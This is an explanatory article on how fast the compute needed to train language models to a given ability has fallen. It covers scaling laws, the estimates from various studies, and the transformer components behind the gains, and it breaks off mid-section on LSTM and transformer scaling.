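# Algorithmic efficiency gains in language models: how fast they come, where they come from and how many remain

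## What does it mean for a language model's algorithms to become more efficient?

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs, training methods and training text, and excludes savings from faster or cheaper chips. The word "algorithmic" is used loosely, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a collection of analyses from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts data quality among the causes.

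A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The network's output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over text, now often trillions of tokens, and an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next.

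Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because its exponential is the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. A loss of 1.96 corresponds to about seven options.

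Compute is measured in FLOP, which are single floating-point operations such as additions or multiplications. Training a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

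### How loss falls with compute

Chinchilla came out of an attempt to find the best use of a fixed training budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of very different sizes. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest over 16 billion, and each saw somewhere between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula:

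L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for the network's finite size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit.

A developer with a fixed budget has to trade the two penalties against each other, since a larger network leaves compute for fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split. At that point a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)), and the best D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the law collapses to a single variable:

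L = E + kC^(-g), where g = ab/(a+b)

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the original fit did not match them, mainly because of rounding and an optimiser that had stopped too early. Their corrected constants are E = 1.82, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. These imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

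The corrected values give g ≈ 0.18. Ten times more compute then removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly fifty times more. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the total loss from about 1.96 to 1.91. A drop of 0.05 looks tiny and is hard to interpret, which is the main reason researchers prefer to express improvements as equivalent increases in compute, in this case tenfold.

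The Chinchilla formula is an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) fits a modified version. On one collection of training runs, its predictions for larger models had about a third of the original formula's error, though the two did about equally well at the furthest extrapolation.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a laboratory's old recipe reaches a certain loss with 10^25 FLOP, and a new recipe reaches the same loss with 10^24. The new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is 10^25 / 10^24 = 10, or one order of magnitude. Laboratories usually call this number a compute multiplier.

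The laboratory can use the gain to match the old model with less compute, or it can train with the new recipe on the full 10^25 FLOP and get a model that the old recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match. The 10^26 FLOP is the run's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain. With the constants above, the loss would be about 1.88, compared with 1.91 under the old recipe. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) depicts the effect of a new recipe as a leftward shift in the curve of ability against compute.

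The gain is a constant, such as 10, only if the old and new curves run parallel, and they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that f grows with C, so a multiplier is incomplete without the compute budget at which it was measured. Separate improvements may also overlap, so multiplying their gains together can overstate the total.

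The switch to Chinchilla's recipe is a real example. Before 2022, developers tended to follow an earlier scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured very large networks and comparatively little text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes the lowest loss reachable under the earlier law at each compute budget and calculates how much compute would match it using Chinchilla's balance of network size and text. The switch cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model.

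The same arithmetic works on benchmark scores. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take a model trained with compute C, add an enhancement, and estimate the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need for the same score. The gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had about 20 times its training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks is above 20. This doesn't make Toolformer the better model overall, because a gain on some benchmarks may not extend to other tasks, whereas extra pretraining compute tends to help with nearly everything.

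### Converting between rates

Researchers report the speed of algorithmic progress as a halving time, a yearly multiplier or the time a tenfold gain takes. If the compute required halves every h months, efficiency multiplies by 2^(12/h) each year. If efficiency multiplies by m each year, a tenfold gain takes 1/log10(m) years.

| Required compute halves every | Yearly gain | Time to gain one order of magnitude |
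|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 4.4 years |
| 12 months | 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 1 year |

Estimates of efficiency gains can look closer together or further apart depending on how they are expressed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats a halving every 8 months, a gain of 4 times a year and a gain of 3 times a year as nearly the same result, since the halving times are 8, 6 and about 7½ months. That is fair over one year, but over five years a gain of 3 times a year compounds to 243 times and a gain of 4 times a year to 1,024 times.

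### The first measurements

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress in neural networks using image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI compared the compute that different networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in the field. On ImageNet, a photograph-labelling test, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks from public code and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that accuracy. The most efficient, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend in chip hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain.

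The figure is fairly sensitive to details. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Lowering the later networks' learning rates more smoothly often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing their final performance.

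Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute. They asked how much more compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012, without better algorithms, until they matched those of 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, which they described as speculative. They thought the efficiency figure was probably too low, because their method measures gains only after some system has reached the target. It therefore leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself, which did something that earlier methods could have done, if at all, only with an enormous amount of compute.

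### Frontier and catch-up progress

Researchers now commonly divide algorithmic progress into catch-up progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached, and frontier progress, which makes the best models better than extra compute alone would have made them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers catch-up progress because it is much easier to observe, requiring only release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well last year's training recipe would have done with this year's compute budget, and hardly anyone pays to run that experiment. Researchers usually estimate the result instead by training a family of smaller models with the old recipe, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating.

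Catch-up and frontier progress probably run at different speeds. Once a strong model exists, other developers can catch up faster because they know its level is attainable and can train smaller models on its outputs (distillation). Distillation does little for the frontier, since, as Epoch AI notes, it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without giving access to higher ones at the largest compute budget so far. But if extra compute improves frontier models very little, matching the gain from a better algorithm there could take enormously more compute.

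Catch-up rates also depend on how efficiently the first model reached a given level. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of the post, one reader objected that some models reach a new level by using extra compute to make up for a poor training recipe, which makes any competent successor look like a huge advance. The author reran the analysis without the suspect models and the results changed only modestly, but the conceptual point holds. The catch-up rate matters for predicting how soon a smaller company can afford a given ability, while the rate of frontier progress matters for predicting how far a leading laboratory could get if its supply of chips stopped growing.

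### Efficiency in training, in inference and in data

All the definitions so far concern training. Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it answers, and a standard transformer needs about two FLOP per parameter per token. A model with half the parameters therefore needs about half the compute for each token. Chinchilla was more efficient than DeepMind's earlier Gopher in both training and inference, because it scored higher with the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters.

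Developers usually have to choose between saving compute in training and saving it when the model runs. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of deliberately going far above this ratio to get a small model that takes little compute to run. Under the corrected scaling law, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters could reach the same loss with about 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. This would take about 30% more training compute but halve the compute needed to generate each token. Measured by training compute alone, the smaller model would be less efficient.

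Developers can also use more inference compute to reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Davidson and colleagues estimate that asking a model to reason step by step before it answers improves results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than 9 times, but uses about 10 times the inference compute. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, rely on the same trade-off. Some of the apparent fall in training compute is therefore a shift of compute from training to inference.

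Algorithms can also become more data-efficient, meaning that a model needs less text, or fewer images, to reach a given level of performance. Hernandez and Brown split their gains into fewer passes through the data and fewer FLOP per pass. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network, used more than twice AlexNet's compute per pass but needed 11 times fewer passes, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. ShuffleNet, a few years later, got most of its 21-fold gain from using less compute per pass. For language models, the difference between data efficiency and compute efficiency matters most when fresh text runs short. Developers can then train on the same text again, but *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, reports that repetition quickly becomes less useful. A method that uses extra compute to learn more from each token saves data but may not save compute.

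### From loss to ability

Few users care about loss for its own sake, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that a "level of performance" can depend on which benchmark one picks. Single benchmarks also wear out, since within a year or two the best models score close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and estimates all of them together from the scores:

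expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Each model needs at least four usable scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 of March 2023 at about 126. A single number hides some of a model's strengths and weaknesses. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.73.

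Pretraining loss does not always track ability in this sense. It is an average over every token, including the many that have no bearing on whether a model can solve a problem, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls it an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Training after pretraining can raise scores a great deal without changing the pretraining loss. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on human instructions and preferences, using about 0.3% of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at more than 3,900-fold on following instructions and at nothing on many other language benchmarks. Scores can also rise for poor reasons, such as developers tuning a model to the tests.

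Converting capability back into compute adds another uncertainty. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that within a family of models that share a recipe, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If the slope of that line is k, a capability rise of Δ at constant compute is a compute-equivalent gain of e^(Δ/k). They estimate k at 0.12 to 0.20, on their own capability scale, across three generations of Meta's Llama models. A rise of 0.3 is therefore a gain of about 12 times with the lowest slope and 4.5 times with the highest.

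## How fast has the compute needed for a given ability fallen?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to about 60× a year. Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could come to accelerate itself in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and found that existing estimates disagreed more about this rate than about any other input to the model. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use the same name for different quantities. The low figures mostly describe typical or leading models, while the high ones describe the smallest model that reaches a fixed score.

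### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the tests themselves. The results were perplexities on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had the publication date, parameter count, amount of training text and score that the analysis needed. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper.

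The team took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and training tokens become more effective each year:

N_eff = N·e^(p(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D·e^(q(Y − Y0))

Y is the publication date, Y0 is a reference date, and p and q are the yearly growth rates to be fitted. A newer model with N parameters performs like an older model with N_eff parameters. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at p + q per year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

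The preferred version of the formula gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The team also tried about 90 variants and ranked them by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, or 2.9 times a year, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 6 times a year, close to the preferred version's interval.

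At the estimated trend, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. Actual training compute grew by a factor of about a million over the same period, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew by a factor of about 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounted for a little under 60% of that growth.

A second method, based on Shapley values, attributes less of the progress to algorithms. It averages each factor's effect on predicted perplexity over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and a better one from 2016, larger models and more text account for 59% of the improvement and algorithms for 41%. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later, scaling accounts for 95% and algorithms for 5%. The paper's overall ranges of 60 to 95% for scaling and 5 to 40% for algorithms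 come from this analysis.

The 22,000-fold estimate is uncertain because it is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Compute and algorithms also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. Part of the gain may depend on compute growth itself, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues) could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small compute budgets.

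The fit also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who has published his own estimate, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the original paper's first author, describes this objection in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence. The review keeps 3 times a year as the central estimate but, using updated data, widens the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times.

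### Benchmark scores instead of loss

Loss on Wikipedia text misses most of what developers gain from training after pretraining, and the data stop in 2023. For a newer estimate, Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the combined ability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and then related ability to training compute:

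C = k·ln F + b

C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is the slope of ability against the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

Across the three Llama families, with four models in each, the average slope was 0.168. Ho and colleagues used it to calculate b for every other model with a known training compute. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. By the conversion e^(Δ/k), the yearly gain is

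exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 5.9

which they round to 6 times a year.

The estimate depends heavily on k. It is a factor of 4 per year with the Llama 2 slope alone and a factor of 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1 and 50. A lower k raises the estimate because compute then explains less of the past improvement, leaving more for b to explain, and because each unit of b is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

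They also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which aren't necessarily the most capable ones, and found a rate of about 9 times a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. The best recipes and the best models can improve at different speeds because a laboratory can top the capability rankings with a mediocre recipe and a very large budget.

### The smallest model that reaches each score

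*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures this more directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. It measures ability with an index of ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. For each of twelve scores on the index, the author lists the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The rate of catch-up at that score is the slope of a line through those models' compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

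The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 16. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 57, rounded up to 60 in the title.

The individual slopes range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3, a model with a very large training budget, was the first in the data to reach. Even without Grok 3, the slope at that score remains above 3,000 times a year. Leaving out the score entirely lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 times a year but hardly changes the median, so the median is the safer figure.

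This kind of calculation can give absurd results when models are released close together. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. The difference in compute came from the two companies' different training recipes and budgets, not from a month of algorithmic progress.

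The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. It picks out the model with the least compute at each score, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set the trend. A few such mistakes led early versions of the analysis to find that the compute needed fell by a factor of around 200 a year.

As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it cost more to run on the tests despite being smaller.

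The author's overall estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of 65 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The author predicted that a year later someone would have reached the same score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. A critic in the comments, who considered the method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13 times. The two therefore agreed fairly well on the measured decline, but the critic argued that benchmark scores overstate real catch-up, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests.

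### What the prices of open models imply

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast models become cheaper to run, rather than to train. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the price of running the benchmark as a function of the model's score and the date. Their main analysis includes only models that had a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

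The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12 a year on competition mathematics. Lower profit margins, cheaper chips and better algorithms all contributed. To exclude the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 a year on mathematics.

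They then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs. This gives 4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2 times a year for the science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3 for mathematics (1.4 to 7.9). The 30% may be slightly wrong, because the title of the hardware analysis they cite refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would make the results about 3.5 and 3.6.

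The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their data, not only those that were good value when they appeared, the gain on mathematics fell to 1.9 times a year and the gain on the science questions disappeared (0.85 times). They argue that developers of the other models had other aims, such as speed. That's plausible, but it means the figure of 3 times a year describes the models that were the best value, not open models in general.

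This factor of 3 also can't be compared directly with the 3 times a year from the 2012–2023 data. If developers always trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a third of the parameters would need a third of the compute for each token it generated but only a ninth of the training compute. In practice they train small models on much more text than that, and the price of running a benchmark also depends on how long the answers are, so there is no simple way to convert one figure into the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in inference compute to distillation, since small models improve whenever developers have a better large model whose outputs they can train them on.

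### A guess from inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth "maybe ~4x/year". He started from the 1.68 times a year that his former team at OpenAI published in 2020, which is equivalent to the 16-month doubling that Hernandez and Brown measured on image classifiers. He thought progress had probably sped up a lot since then. He said laboratories regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. Two gains of 2 times, or about eight of 1.2 times, would produce roughly a fourfold improvement in a year.

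Amodei gave no data, although he has presumably seen results that outsiders haven't. He also counts gains from running a model more efficiently on the same chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that this risks counting some gains twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and uses only 40% of the larger cluster's capacity. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, the laboratory could call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But anyone who measures the growth in FLOP performed has already counted it as more compute.

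The same post argues that the compute needed can't have been falling by a factor of 4 a year for long, because seven years at that rate would make a 16,000-fold fall. It compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small public training project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Cheaper hardware explains roughly a factor of 6 in that 600-fold fall, which leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or about 1.9 a year. This rate is for very small models, however, and some improvements matter more at larger scales.

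### Estimates from 2026

One dataset yields several of these rates, which makes the disagreement easier to understand. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, developer and release period. Models from the last period needed 7.5 times less compute than models from the first to reach the same score. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute needed fell by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to the historical baseline.

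Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest model that reached a fixed, fairly low score. Among major developers, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, or 7 a year. When they included small developers, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000, or 90 a year. The same models and test can therefore give a yearly factor of 3.5, 7 or 90, depending on whether one follows the average model or the smallest one that reached the score, and on which developers one includes.

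Even after allowing for date, developer and compute, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency among the major developers' models was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. As developers release more models, the most efficient one at any given score will tend to be further ahead of the average, even if the average recipe stays the same. A catch-up rate includes this effect as well as real improvements in recipes.

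*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much less change over time. It used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to fit curves that estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score near the top of what developers achieved. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, and the share of models below the curve differed from the predicted share by less than 2%. The curve for mathematical reasoning kept rising over time.

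This is hard to reconcile with general progress of several times a year. If the compute needed for a given score were falling quickly on all tasks, newer models should have risen well above the old curves. Tests on which models already score near the maximum may hide some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that recent gains have been uneven, with mathematics improving more than the other skills. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found rises to 11-fold on a mathematics test, which is a milder version of the same pattern.

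Epoch AI's review estimates that the total training compute needed for a given ability, including compute used after pretraining, falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho describes this as a personal best guess. It is higher than the older figure of 3 partly because most estimates capture little of the progress in training after pretraining, since developers publish so little about the compute it uses. The review also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about the same training compute. The newer model scored much higher on a general knowledge test, and the difference converts to a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

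### Which figure answers which question

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 times | Pretraining to a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 times | Training a typical model to a given test score |
| Amodei's guess | about 4 times | Training at a leading laboratory, including better use of chips |
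| Ho and colleagues | about 6 times | Training to a given ability, judged from the most capable models |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 to 60 times | Training the most economical model that reaches a given score |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 times | Running an open model at a given score |

Distillation explains part of the gap between the catch-up rate and the other rates, because the usual accounts leave out the compute used to train the larger model, or teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a nominal gain of more than 30 times, available only to someone who already has the teacher.

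Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they wanted to know what compute can achieve at the frontier. The catch-up analysis includes them because existing models will help train future ones. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. In practice, distilled models are hard to separate from others because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

Reasoning models widen the gap further, because the catch-up analysis takes each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counts only training compute, not the compute used for reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant, scores among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast.

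The catch-up rate is the one that matters for regulation. Some proposals would require oversight of training runs above a fixed amount of compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold has to come down as dangerous abilities take less compute to train. It cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for how fast the required compute falls. If a dangerous ability first takes 10^26 FLOP, the requirement would fall to 10^24 FLOP in just over four years at the slowest rate in that range and in about 13 months at the fastest.

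The lower estimates are better for forecasting the best models. All the outside estimates are indirect, because none uses the loss curves that laboratories record for their own largest training runs. From the published data, I find it hard to be more precise than saying that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year.

### How algorithms and compute multiply

Training compute has grown about as fast as the faster of these frontier estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for annual growth since 2020. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates growth by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. These are averages over many models, and a new flagship doesn't always use more compute than the last.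 Epoch AI found, for example, that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Suppose a laboratory trains its best model this year with 10^26 FLOP. If it keeps to the trend, next year's model will use 5 × 10^26. If its recipe also becomes 3 times as efficient, the new model will be as good as one trained by the old recipe with

5 × 10^26 × 3 = 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

After one year, effective compute has grown 15-fold, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. More physical compute accounts for 0.7 orders of magnitude and better algorithms for 0.5. After two years at the same rates, effective compute will have grown 15 × 15 = 225-fold.

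| Algorithmic progress per year | Effective compute per year | Effective compute after two years | Share from algorithms (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 225 times | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 900 times | 53% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 2,500 times | 59% |

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines slightly different numbers. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25 times a year, then rounds this down to 10 to be conservative.

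The catch-up rate doesn't belong in this calculation. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year on their scale. With their slope of 0.168, effective compute growth of 30 times a year (5 × 6) would raise ability by 0.168 × ln 30 ≈ 0.57 a year. The two figures should agree, because the estimate of 6 times a year comes from the same data. Using the catch-up rate of 60 instead of 6 gives effective compute growth of 300 times a year and a rise in ability of 0.96 a year, far more than the observed 0.55.

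Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger role than any row of the table does. They find that it explains 77% of the best early model's score and 88% of the best late model's. But the training compute of their top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold in under two and a half years, while the wider trend of 5 times a year would have produced less than 50-fold growth. Because these models are not typical, the percentages may overstate compute's contribution.

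Training compute may not keep growing 5 times a year. About a third of its growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. If training compute slowed to that pace and algorithms kept improving 3 times a year, effective compute would grow 7.5 times a year instead of 15, and algorithms would supply just over half of the growth.

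## Which changes to models and training produced the gains?

Up to 2023, two changes produced most of the measured reduction in the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Developers replaced an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and later corrected the balance between network size and the amount of training text. Both changes save more at larger compute budgets, so growth in compute produced part of what earlier estimates counted as algorithmic progress.

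The main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each change contributed to the estimated 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. They ran experiments on small networks and used figures from other papers for the changes they couldn't test.

### Removing one component at a time

An ablation experiment removes one component of a system, or swaps it for an older version, and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They reverted one component and trained the network on 20 tokens per parameter, trying several learning rates (the size of each training step). They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. The ratio of these amounts is the newer component's compute-equivalent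 gain.

| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | Applies a nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | Gives the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
| Normalising after each layer to normalising before it | Keeps the numbers passing between layers at a steady size | 1.87 times |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedules | Changes the size of the training steps during the run | under 1.05 times |
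| SGD to AdamW | Turns the measured errors into changes to the parameters | 1.67 times |

None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once (all but the optimiser). If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be about 3.55 times as efficient as this "retro" version, but they measured only 1.33 times. An old component probably works worse alongside new ones than in its original design, so reverting components one at a time exaggerates the importance of each.

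They also found that papers proposing a new component tend to report larger gains than later papers that use it only for comparison. But their own tests may understate the gains from some components. Rotary encoding, for example, was designed partly for long texts, and the networks processed only 128 tokens at a time.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size. If a word matters 500 tokens later, the memory has to retain some information about it through 500 updates. A transformer instead uses attention, which gives each token direct access to all the earlier tokens in the context. For each prediction, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is and takes a weighted average of their information.

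Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers, but fell behind on later ones. This suggests one reason for the transformer's growing advantage. Small models mostly learn which words tend to appear close together, which an LSTM can also learn. Larger models can also learn patterns that span long stretches of text. Transformers also process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, which saves a lot of time but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

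To measure how the advantage changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20 million for the LSTMs. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached at each compute budget:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

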